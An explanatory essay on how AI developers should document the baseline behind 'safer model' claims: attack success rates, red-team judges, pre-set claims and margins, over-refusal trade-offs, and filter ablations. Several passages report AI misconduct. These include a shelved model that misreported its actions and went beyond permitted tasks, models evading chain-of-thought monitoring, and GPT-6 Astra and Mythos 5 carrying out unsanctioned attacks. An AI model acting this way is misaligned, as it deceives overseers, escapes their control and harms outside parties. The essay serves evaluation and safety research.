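# How AI developers should document the baseline for claims that a model is safer

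## What a claim that a model is safer compares

A claim that an artificial intelligence (AI) model is "safer" compares the model with a reference point, which may be the developer's earlier model, the same model without one of its protections, a competitor's product, or a world in which nobody has the model. The reference point and the test conditions together form the baseline of the claim. Two developers can both write "our new model is safer" and mean very different things because they used different baselines.

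Most such claims concern large language models, programs that learn from large collections of text to write a reply to a user's request, or prompt. Some users ask for help with something harmful, such as a fraudulent email or a weapon. A safeguard is anything a developer adds to reduce that harm, and developers usually combine several. *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, from Help Net Security, lists training that makes a model refuse harmful prompts, filters on the model's input and output, and tracking tools after release. "Safer" may therefore describe a model on its own or a model with all its filters.

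Developers look for weaknesses through red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system behave harmfully. Much red teaming produces examples and no statistics, but a single alarming reply that nobody expected can be very valuable. When testers do count, they usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful goals that they achieved. The name is slightly misleading because, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, the unit is the goal (such as getting instructions for a phishing website), not the single attack. A judge also has to decide whether a given reply counts as a success. The judge can be a person, a panel, another model, or something as crude as a search for phrases of refusal.

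In an invented example, a developer tests an old model, O, and a new model, N, on the same 2,000 harmful requests. O complies with 80 of them, an attack success rate of 4%, and N complies with 40, or 2%. The developer wants to announce that N is "twice as safe".

### Three statements in one announcement

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft distinguish descriptive, inferential and evaluative statements, which people often conflate when they compare attack success rates. The developer's announcement contains one of each.

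The descriptive statement is that N complied with 40 requests and O with 80. To make it, the developer needs only an honest count, with a log showing that both models received all 2,000 requests and that the same judge marked the replies. The statement holds only for those requests, those settings and that judge. The developer can report the same counts by saying that N complied half as often as O, or that N did not comply with 98% of the requests, compared with 96% for O. The first wording makes it easy to call N twice as safe, while the second suggests an improvement of about 2%. The number of requests a model complies with can halve, but safety has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what doubling it would mean.

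Hardly anyone who reads the announcement cares about those particular 2,000 requests. Readers want to know about the requests that people will send next month, and a statement about those is inferential: N would comply less often than O in a wider population of requests. The quantity of interest is now the estimand, the figure in the wider population that the test result serves to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues write it, in its simplest form, as

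α = Pr[ s(L(P); P) = 1 ], with P drawn from D.

Here P is a harmful request, D is the population of such requests, L(P) is the model's reply, and s is the true criterion of success, equal to 1 when the reply is harmful in the sense that matters. The developer never observes α. It observes an attack success rate,

ASR = (1/n) × Σ J(L(Pᵢ); Pᵢ),

which is the average verdict of an actual judge, J, over the n requests on an actual list. The announcement says something about α for O and α for N. The developer has 4% and 2%, which are estimates of them.

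Luck would be a poor explanation for a gap of 40 if the 2,000 requests were a random draw from D, but test lists are seldom random draws. A safety team writes them or takes them from a published collection. If the team gathered its list partly from requests that had already got past O, the list will overstate O's rate, and almost any successor will look better on it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, makes a similar distinction for benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. It separates a model's accuracy on the questions in the set from its accuracy across all similar questions. The second figure is more uncertain because the choice of questions adds uncertainty, so two models may differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

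The evaluative statement is that N is safer. Here the developer needs a reason to believe that the rate of compliance is a good indicator of safety, and more data of the same kind will not supply one. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of a harm. A count of compliances speaks to the probability, and only in part. Suppose that O's 80 replies were mostly feeble scam emails, while N's 40 included several workable plans for a serious crime. N would then comply half as often and could still be the more dangerous model. (Whether either model adds to the danger that would exist without it, its marginal risk, is a separate matter again.)

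Some of the test requests may also not be harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found a request for tips on using adult dating apps in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts. Of the ten prompts filed under political activities, they judged that one would clearly break the provider's policy if the model complied, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. A model that learns to refuse harmless requests scores better on such a test without protecting anyone.

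A model can also appear safer because it refuses more requests. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) call a system that does nothing "vacuously safe" and want safety scores read alongside capability scores. Three of the eight systems they tested gave fewer unsafe replies to harmful requests reworked to get past safeguards than to the original versions. They leave open whether those systems are robust or just refuse anything that looks like an attack, whatever it asks for. N could likewise have reached its 2% by refusing everyone who asks about overdoses, including nurses.

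The developer can already defend the claim "N complied with 40 of our 2,000 requests and O with 80." Claiming "N complies less often" requires an argument about where the requests came from, and claiming "N is safer" requires a further argument about how compliance relates to harm. The developer probably can't defend "N is twice as safe" with any evidence of this kind.

### Two conditions for a meaningful comparison

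Chouldechova and colleagues give a parallel from medicine. In an imaginary trial, 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, against 65% of patients on a new one. Before calling the new treatment superior, a doctor would ask whether the result extends beyond the patients in the trial, and then about side effects and perhaps cost. If the researchers had instead compared survival after three years on the standard treatment with survival after two years on the new one, the comparison would not show which treatment is better, because more patients are alive after two years than after three on any treatment. Enrolling ten times as many patients would not help, since it would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong difference.

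No competent medical journal would accept that comparison. The equivalent mistake in AI testing is to compare figures for O and N that estimate different things, and it is easy to miss because both figures are called "attack success rate". Testers may have made many attempts at each request with O but only one with N. They may have tested O without a filter and N with one. They may have used requests about fraud for O and requests about hate speech for N, with no reason to think the two lists were equally hard.

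Chouldechova and colleagues conclude from this that a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two underlying quantities are comparable, so that a difference between them would bear on the claim. For O and N, this normally means the same criterion s, population D and conditions of attack. The second, measurement validity, is that each measured rate reflects the quantity it stands for, so the judge J must closely approximate the criterion s, and the list of requests must closely approximate the population D.

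Both conditions can fail even when a developer runs the identical test on both models, so using the same test does not by itself make the 4% and the 2% comparable. If the 2,000 requests were in N's training data, N may have learned to refuse those requests in particular, in which case the same list would no longer measure for N what it measured for O. A judge that makes more mistakes on one model's replies than on the other's can also produce a gap where none exists. Nor is an identical procedure always necessary. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a system for Canada, where a fair test of toxic speech needs one definition of toxicity but different materials in English and French.

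*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which report an attack success rate. Only five papers develop their own definition of harm, and 23 give none. Most of the rest borrow a definition from earlier work or leave it to the judge model. The review covers academic venues and may miss industry reports, so it does not show what developers do in their own announcements. Still, a developer who follows the usual academic practice will often report a rate without a stated criterion. That omission matters for a difference as small as the one in the example, because eight judges applied to identical replies in the same study gave rates from 1.9% to 7.7%, a range that includes both O's figure and N's.

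### The baseline record

To satisfy the two conditions, a developer has to make a series of choices, and it can make each one before or after seeing the results. A baseline record (a working label, not an industry term) is a document that fixes these choices beforehand. Each of its five parts prevents the developer from making the claim look stronger later in a particular way.

| Part of the record | What the developer writes down | What it could do if it chose after the results |
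|---|---|---|
| Claim | The sentence it hopes to publish, with the harms and the population of requests that the sentence covers | Find that N improved on fraud and got worse on self-harm, and announce the fraud result as "safer" |
| Comparison system | The exact version of O, and which of its safeguards are on | Pick whichever earlier version did worst |
| Conditions | The requests, the settings and the number of attempts for each model | Drop the list on which N did badly as "unrepresentative" |
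| Attackers and judges | Who attacks, who decides what counts as harmful, by what definition and with what expertise | Try several judges and keep the one that shows the widest gap |
| Analysis | How to count empty and partial replies, how to calculate the difference, and which result would defeat the claim | Settle the doubtful replies in N's favour |

Part of the danger in the right-hand column is that running more comparisons raises the chance of a false positive. Suppose that O and N are equally safe, and that the developer runs ten independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of showing a significant advantage for N through luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A developer that publishes only that comparison can mislead readers even though every number it reports is accurate.

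Something similar has happened with capability rankings. Chatbot Arena is a public site that ranks models by users' votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site let a few favoured companies test several versions of a model in private and submit only the score of the version they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site confirmed that multiple entries give an advantage even when the underlying models are identical. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, cite Meta, which tried 27 variants of its Llama 4 model before one release and put out the best. They note that variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, so 27 of them are less likely to produce a high score by luck than 27 unrelated models. Under the assumptions Yang and Chen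 try, the 27 variants amount to somewhere between 5 and 19 independent tries. The comparisons open to the developer of N would overlap too, so the 40% is probably too high. But an outsider cannot work out the right figure, because the developer has not published the comparisons that N lost.

This can happen without bad faith. Developers have an incentive to show their systems in a favourable light, as *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges, but hindsight alone accounts for much of the problem. *Reproducibility* (2025) describes how researchers who have seen their data form a new hypothesis to fit it and then become overconfident in it. Similarly, a team that has seen N do badly on one list of requests will find real faults in that list, but it would also have found faults in the other lists if it had looked for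 them.

Even the smallest details in the record can decide a result. *IatroBench* (2026), which tests whether models withhold medical information that people need, had a public plan before the main data collection. The plan excluded empty replies and averaged the scores within each scenario. The researchers instead scored individual replies and gave GPT-5.2's empty ones a 4 for harmful omission. Under the original plan, five of the six models show the predicted harm, and GPT-5.2 narrowly does not (p = 0.08). Reasonable people could defend either treatment of empty replies. Readers can weigh the two only because the plan existed first and the researchers published a table of their departures from it.

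A baseline record still allows the developer to change its procedure. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. If they later refine the procedure, it advises them to document what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. The Network, a group of government bodies, wrote this mainly for automated tests of capability and left red teaming outside its scope, but the advice applies here too. If the developer of N finds partway through testing that its judge marks polite refusals as harmful, it should replace the judge and record the old rule, the new rule and the count of compliances under each.

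## Writing the claim before the tests are run

A developer can defend the claim "N is safer than O" against almost any result. If N does worse on requests about fraud, the developer can say the claim was about weapons, and if N does worse on everything, that it was about the product with all its filters on. A testable claim rules out some results, so before either model receives a request, the developer should be able to describe a result that would make it withdraw the claim.

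Published claims are often incomplete. In a safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI writes that Astra is less likely than GPT‑5.6 Sol to break rules on security and safety "overall". The claim includes a comparison system (an earlier OpenAI model), a direction and a kind of behaviour, but not the size of the difference. The word "overall" also leaves open whether Astra violates some restrictions more often. In the same overview, OpenAI reports that models of the Astra class could evade monitoring of their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try. Both findings can be true, but a reader who saw only the first would get too favourable an impression of the model's safety.

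### What the developer has to name

The developer of N should start by naming the harms its claim covers. Its 2,000 requests concern fraud, weapons and self-harm, so the claim can't extend to other harms, such as hate speech.

The claim should also state who the users are and what they use the model for. An adult typing into a chat app is in a different position from a company that builds its own product on the model and may leave out the developer's filters. The situation also changes when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with software tools. A model that declines to explain a crime in conversation might still take a harmful step during a long task, and a test of single questions would not reveal it.

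The claim also needs to specify the exact version of the product, including its filters, because the developer can change the filters after launch without changing the product's name.

The claim should also specify the direction of the change and its minimum size. With enough requests, a fall from 4% to 3.9% becomes statistically significant, though few people would call it an improvement worth announcing. The developer should state the minimum both in percentage points and as a proportion of the baseline rate, because halving a rate from 4% to 2% leaves users in a very different situation from halving it from 60% to 30%.

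Finally, the developer lists what must not get worse. If it has promised in advance that no category will get worse, it can't use an improvement on fraud to offset a decline on self-harm, even if the average failure rate falls.

### Better, no worse, or below a limit

Let r_O and r_N stand for the rates at which O and N give harmful answers in the population that the claim covers. The developer can then claim any of the following:

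- N is better than the baseline: r_O − r_N ≥ d
- N is no worse than the baseline: r_N − r_O ≤ m
- N is below a fixed limit: r_N ≤ L

The developer has to choose d, m and L before testing. The number m is the non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that still counts as "no less safe", and the developer has to justify it separately.

A claim of "no worse" suits a model that the developer built for a reason other than safety, such as lower cost. Developers can easily mistake a failure to show "better" for proof of "no worse". If a test with 20 requests finds no significant difference between O and N, the developer has learned mainly that 20 requests are too few.

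Fixed risk limits have long been used outside AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the US aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should be no more likely than one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator calls a member of the public's risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. One argument for setting such limits in advance is that they make it harder for a company to talk itself into accepting whatever risk it finds. An argument against them is that they give the company a reason to produce low estimates.

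For AI, Koessler and colleagues think the estimates are still too unreliable for a strict rule of this kind. They recommend that companies define limits on risk, use them to help set capability thresholds (levels of ability that call for extra safeguards), and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. The developer of N should be similarly modest about its own limit. If it promises a rate below 3%, it is limiting how often N complies with harmful requests, and nobody has shown how much injury or loss results each time N complies.

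The forms can lead to different conclusions about the same model. At 2%, N is better than O but fails a limit of 1%. A later model at 4.5% would pass a limit of 5% but be worse than O. A developer can use more than one form in the same claim, and probably should for severe harms, because if last year's model was dangerous, a safer one may be dangerous too.

### When a relative claim misleads

A lower rate does not guarantee fewer harmful answers. Suppose users send O a million harmful requests a week and the 4% rate from the test holds in practice. O gives 40,000 harmful answers a week. N then replaces it, is more popular, and receives 3 million harmful requests a week, so at a 2% rate it gives 60,000 harmful answers.

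The weekly total is the volume of harmful requests multiplied by the rate, V × r. It falls only if the volume grows by a smaller factor than the rate shrinks:

V_N / V_O < r_O / r_N.

For N the right-hand side is 2, so the benefit of the lower rate has gone once harmful requests double.

The claim about the rate is still true. If the same 3 million requests would have reached O anyway, O would have given 120,000 harmful answers, and the developer did well to replace it. If users brought their requests from a more compliant competitor, harmful answers may even have fallen across the industry. But if N attracted criminals because it is more useful to them, the developer has added to the problem while truthfully reporting a lower rate. Developers can use the rate to choose between two models that would face the same requests, but it doesn't show whether people now receive more harmful help than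 they did last year.

A fixed limit does not solve this by itself, because most limits are also rates. The aviation rule limits failures per flight-hour, so the expected number of failures grows as people fly more. A developer promising fewer harmful answers in total has to set a limit on the total and estimate the volume after release. If it can't do that, it should say that its claim applies only per request.

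### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI appears to have held back a model because it failed on things that must not get worse. The company said on 28 September that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal testing found that the model did not meet OpenAI's own safety and alignment standards. In some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or for telling users about its work.

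NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports Jain's comment that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on "model laziness", including a tendency to give up when a task became hard, but that this was not enough. If OpenAI had averaged persistence, obedience to limits and honest reporting into one score, the gain on persistence might have hidden the other two results.

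It is less clear which form of standard OpenAI applied. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on authorised scope and one on reporting its actions. That would fail a standard of "no worse than the baseline". Jain's "bar" sounds more like a fixed limit, which a model could miss even if it improved on its predecessor. Rai doesn't give a figure for the bar or name the tests, so an outsider can't tell whether the model missed narrowly, or whether OpenAI wrote the bar down before it saw the results.

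OpenAI at least gave something up when it scrapped the release. Anews' *OpenAI scraps release of newest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the decision came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company usually launches new products. It also came a week after OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models, following a run of incidents in which its models had broken into outside companies' websites. Public pressure may have influenced the decision as much as any internal standard did.

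### Refusing harmless requests

Anews reports that Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and "avoiding laziness". An agent that does nothing will never exceed its authority, and the equivalent in a chat app is a model that refuses everything.

Suppose the developer tests such a model, R, alongside O and N. R answers every request with the same apology, so it complies with none of the 2,000 harmful requests and its attack success rate is a perfect 0%. The developer then sends all three models 2,000 harmless requests on the same subjects, including a nurse's question about overdoses and a bank clerk's question about common scams.

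| Model | Harmful requests answered, of 2,000 | Harmless requests refused, of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| O | 80 (4%) | 60 (3%) |
| N | 40 (2%) | 80 (4%) |
| R | 0 (0%) | 2,000 (100%) |

The second column of figures shows that R refuses almost all harmless requests and that N refuses slightly more of them than O does. The developer can work out how many of these refusals each replacement would add for every harmful answer it prevents. Suppose the app receives 1 million harmful requests and 10 million harmless ones on these subjects each week. Replacing O with N would prevent 20,000 harmful answers and add 100,000 refusals of harmless requests, or five for each harmful answer prevented. Replacing O with R would prevent 40,000 harmful answers and add 9.7 million refusals, or more than 240 for each.

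Whether five refusals are acceptable depends on the harm they prevent. Nearly everyone would accept them to keep a weapon out of a murderer's hands, but fewer would accept them to stop a clumsy scam email that most spam filters would catch anyway. Refusals can also do harm, as when a model withholds medical information that a patient needs. The developer can't settle this by testing, but it can report both the refusals and the harm they prevent so that readers can judge the tradeoff.

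The developer should choose the harmless requests as carefully as the harmful ones. If they are all as simple as asking for a soup recipe, O and N will both refuse almost none of them, and the test won't distinguish the two models. The list should include borderline requests that a cautious model might refuse, although reasonable judges will disagree about some of them. The developer should also decide in advance whether a vague or evasive answer counts as a refusal. Otherwise, N's measured refusal rate could fall just because it replies at length without helping.

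### Safety scores that follow capability

A model's score on a safety test can also rise simply because the model is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines how often this happens. The title is the paper's term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

They began with a general capability score for each of 26 chat models, based on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They arranged the results in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled the columns so that no benchmark dominated. Principal component analysis then gave them PC₁, the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is its position along that combination:

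capability score of i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ.

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation ranges from −100%, when one ranking is the reverse of the other, to 100%, when they are identical. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

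| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Three sets of attacks on refusals | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
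| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so ETHICS and TruthfulQA followed general capability more closely than one capability test typically followed another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. They also found that developers, including Google DeepMind, had cited part of a bias benchmark as evidence of safety when that part had a 76.8% correlation with capability. The benchmark's creators had included it only as a contrast to the real test.

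The choice of formula alone can make a more accurate model look better calibrated. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so its answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Suppose O is right on 60% of questions and always gives 60% confidence, while N is right on 90% and always gives 90%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but O's Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and N's is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, only because N is more accurate. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure that isolates calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

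Ren and colleagues advise developers not to claim improved safety unless safety has improved by more than the gain in capability would explain. This seems too strict for some claims. A patient who receives fewer wrong answers about drug doses is better off, whether the developer worked on safety or trained a larger model. The developer can say that N makes fewer errors about doses. It should not present the result as evidence that its safety work succeeded, or that N is safer in general, since the knowledge that helps the patient may also help a poisoner. The figure for biological weapons in the table is consistent with this concern.

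The developer of N also cannot simply look up its own test in this table. The models in it date from 2024 or earlier and are weak by current standards. There are only 26 of them, so a correlation below about 39% is hard to tell from chance, and the correlations for Discrim-Eval and two of the three sets of attacks are below that. A low correlation shows only that a benchmark measures something other than general capability, not that the benchmark is good. Ren and colleagues want developers to reassess the benchmarks regularly as training methods change.

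More recent evidence gives no reason to expect that improving a model's capability now also makes it safer. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly better than OpenAI's earlier models at finishing difficult tasks unaided but also more deceptive than its predecessor, while OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra broke fewer restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. These are single comparisons by one company and don't establish how capability and safety correlate across models. For its own record, the developer should run the same capability tests on O and N and, if it can obtain scores for enough current models, calculate how closely scores on its safety test correlate with capability scores.

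### The claim about O and N

Before testing, the developer could have replaced "N is twice as safe" with something like this:

> In our chat app for adults, with the standard filters on for both models, N (release 1.0) gives harmful answers to English-language requests about fraud, weapons and self-harm at least half a percentage point less often than O (final release). N's rate of harmful answers is at most half a point above O's in each of the three categories, and it is below 1% for weapons. N refuses at most three percentage points more of the harmless requests on the same subjects than O does. We will publish both models' capability scores with the result. We make no claim about the weekly number of harmful answers, about N without its filters, or about N as an agent.

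The figures are only illustrative, and the developer would have to defend each of them, but the claim can now fail. If N answered 2% of the harmful requests overall and 1.5% of those about weapons, the developer would have to withdraw the claim, even though the overall rate had halved.

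## Choosing the system to compare against

The developer's claim compares N with O's final release because N will replace O. The developer could instead have compared N with N without its filters, a competitor's app, or a reference system that an outside body maintains. N could do well in one comparison and badly in another because they test different things.

### The developer's previous model

Many of O's users will soon be moved to N, so the comparison with O matters most to them. It is also the easiest comparison to run well, because the developer owns both models and can send them the same requests on the same day.

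The comparison can't show why the rate changed. The developer probably changed the training data, the safety training and the filters between O and N, and a single figure for each product mixes the effects of all three. The comparison also can't show that either model is safe enough to sell.

"Previous" can be ambiguous. After OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Its predecessor could be GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released, or the shelved model, which would be much easier to improve on. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) shows how much the choice can matter. AISI disabled the models' safeguards and asked them to break into a simulated company network. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra is therefore much better at hacking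 than Sol. It succeeded no more often than GPT-6 Astra, but its median run took 15.4 hours instead of 42.6 and cost $168 instead of $429.

Developers should therefore record O's settings and whether users have that version now, along with its exact version and safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues include the settings in their notation for the system. They write the reply to a prompt P as L(P; φ), where φ includes the developer's standing instructions to the model, so changing φ changes the comparison system.

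### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI and AISI both compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol and reached opposite conclusions. OpenAI called Astra "better aligned" and stronger at staying within its authorised scope. In the model's system card, OpenAI reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent. AISI announced on 28 September that in its own simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models.

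*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes an incident in July in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people unconnected to the test AISI was running. This gave AISI reason to examine how OpenAI's models would behave in similar situations. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran 100 simulated scenarios five times each. The model had to solve a difficult security challenge against a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and the model seemed to have internet access by accident. Other language models simulated everything the model interacted with, so no real system was at risk.

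Souly and colleagues counted how often each model attacked software outside the challenge to solve it. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The researchers tested GPT-5.5 on fewer scenarios than the other two but expect its result to be indicative.

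The researchers switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which OpenAI designed to block this activity, to see what the model itself would do. They think the safeguards would probably have stopped much of it. The result therefore doesn't show how often Astra would carry out such an attack as sold, or whether it would do so more often than Sol's product. Suppose the safeguards stop 90% of Astra's attacks and 50% of Sol's. The rates would then fall to 2.9% for Astra and 3.2% for Sol. Those percentages are invented, and the study doesn't give the real ones, but in these scenarios Astra attacked more often than Sol, so its safeguards would have more to stop.

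For part of the study, the researchers picked ten scenarios because Astra had misbehaved in them most often in early testing. Astra reached the most serious stage in 26 of 50 runs of these scenarios. When the researchers added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the count fell to 4 of 49. The two counts are a good measure of the sentence's effect because they compare Astra with itself. But 26 of 50 would be a poor estimate of how Astra behaves in general, and it would be unfair to compare it with Sol's 6.3%.

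Astra also remarked more often than its predecessors that its surroundings looked simulated, and it sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues can't say how much of the increase this explains. They still find the behaviour worrying, partly because Astra often attacked while unsure whether its targets were real, and partly because it broke the rules of the test whether they were real or not. The second reason is a convincing criticism of how Astra follows instructions, but it is weaker evidence of what Astra would do to a target it believed to be real.

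OpenAI and AISI can both be right, because OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding tasks, while AISI built situations that gave a model a reason to break the rules. A model can behave better across ordinary work overall and worse on rare, difficult tasks. A company that wants help with routine code should give more weight to OpenAI's result, but AISI's matters more for one that plans to have Astra work unsupervised on a hard security problem.

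### The same model without its safeguard

To measure a filter's effect, the developer has to test N with and without it. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between the two rates is due to the filter or to chance. Comparing N with O, a competitor or a reference system can't isolate the filter's effect, because those systems also differ from N in other ways.

Suppose that O had an old filter that stopped half of its harmful answers, and that N comes with a new one that stops four-fifths. The developer tests every combination:

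| Model | No filter | Old filter | New filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 8% | 4% | 1.6% |
| N | 10% | 5% | 2% |

The announcement compares O with the old filter (4%) and N with the new one (2%), which is a fair comparison of the two products. But N does worse than O in every column. The new filter accounts for the whole improvement, and the developer could have reached 1.6% by keeping O and changing only the filter.

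It is tempting to go further and say how many points each change contributed. Write r(O, old) for O's rate with the old filter, and so on. Then

r(O, old) − r(N, new) = [r(O, old) − r(N, old)] + [r(N, old) − r(N, new)] = −1 + 3 = 2 percentage points.

On this calculation, the new model made the result one point worse and the new filter made it three points better. If the developer changes the filter first and the model second, the filter improves the result by 2.4 points and the model worsens it by 0.4. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because a filter that stops a fixed share of harmful answers stops more of them when the model produces more. The developer should publish the whole table, which doesn't depend on the order.

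Researchers at FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation, argue in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that companies should report results before and after they apply safeguards. The result before safeguards indicates what an attacker could get from the model by bypassing them, retraining the model or stealing it. The result afterwards shows whether the safeguards work. A low score with safeguards on can mean only that the model has little relevant knowledge, and the same safeguards may fail on a later model that has more.

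In one case study, researchers tested four models from 2024. They measured each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger its safeguards, then turned those questions into dangerous requests and counted how often the model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
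| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

o1 looks about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro if you read only the last column, but it would be more useful to a poisoner who got past its refusals. The middle column alone makes it look as dangerous as GPT-4o. The chemistry questions are only a stand-in for testing the models without safeguards, which the researchers couldn't do because they had no access to such versions.

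A developer does have that access, but it needs to say exactly what it removed. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* criticises Anthropic for testing "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without clearly defining the term. If the developer of N switches off the output filter but leaves the refusal training in place, it has measured a version of N that still has a safeguard.

The comparison doesn't show whether N is safe enough, or whether it is safer than O. A large effect isn't necessarily a good sign. In the invented table, the new filter removes 8 points from N and only 6.4 from O because N is worse without it.

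### OpenAI's two comparisons of safe completions

A developer can isolate the effect of a filter by switching it off, but to isolate the effect of a training method, it has to train a second model that differs in that method and as little else as possible. OpenAI did this in 2025 and also published a comparison between released models, so readers can see how the two comparisons differ.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) aims to replace training that taught models either to answer a request in full or to refuse it. That approach works poorly for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate purpose or a harmful one. OpenAI's o3 model answered one such question in full when it sounded technical, but refused to give the same information when the wording sounded suspicious.

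Safe-completion training looks at the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. Each answer receives a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1, and the model's reward is

r = h × s.

A detailed answer that seriously breaks the rules has s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but has a low h, so it gets little reward. The model gets the most reward by helping as much as the rules allow, sometimes by offering general information or a safer alternative.

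For the controlled comparison, the researchers trained two models resembling OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the remaining data the same. The other comparison was between o3, which had refusal training, and GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe completions but also differed in architecture, data and general ability. Both pairs answered about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and a model judged the answers. The researchers added 620 prompts related to biological risks, and asked human reviewers to judge answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour.

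| Test of safety | Controlled pair | Released pair |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use prompts | Safe completions safer | GPT-5 Thinking safer by 9 points |
| Malicious prompts | About the same | GPT-5 Thinking safer by 10 points |
| Biological risk prompts | About the same | GPT-5 Thinking much safer |
| Answers that human reviewers rated safe | 90%, against 87% for refusal training | 90%, against 85% for o3 |

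The controlled pair shows no large safety gain from safe completions on malicious and biological prompts, though readers would probably have inferred one if OpenAI had published only the last column. On the biological prompts, the new method made safe answers about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale and did not change safety. The rest of GPT-5 Thinking's advantage could come from its greater ability or its other training. Yuan and colleagues suggest that safe completions suit stronger models especially well, which is plausible, but they would need a controlled pair of GPT-5's strength to show it.

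Both models in the controlled pair had safety training, so the comparison measures the effect of swapping one method for another. It doesn't show how much either method improves on a model with no safety training. A developer that runs a test like this should record both training methods and every other known difference between the models.

### A competitor's model

A customer choosing between two apps needs to know how a developer's model compares with a competitor's product, but the developer is badly placed to make that comparison. It wants its own model to win. It can usually reach the competitor's product only through a public service, where it can't switch off the filters or check whether the provider changed something during the test. Its test prompts may also favour its own model, especially if some of them were in that model's training data.

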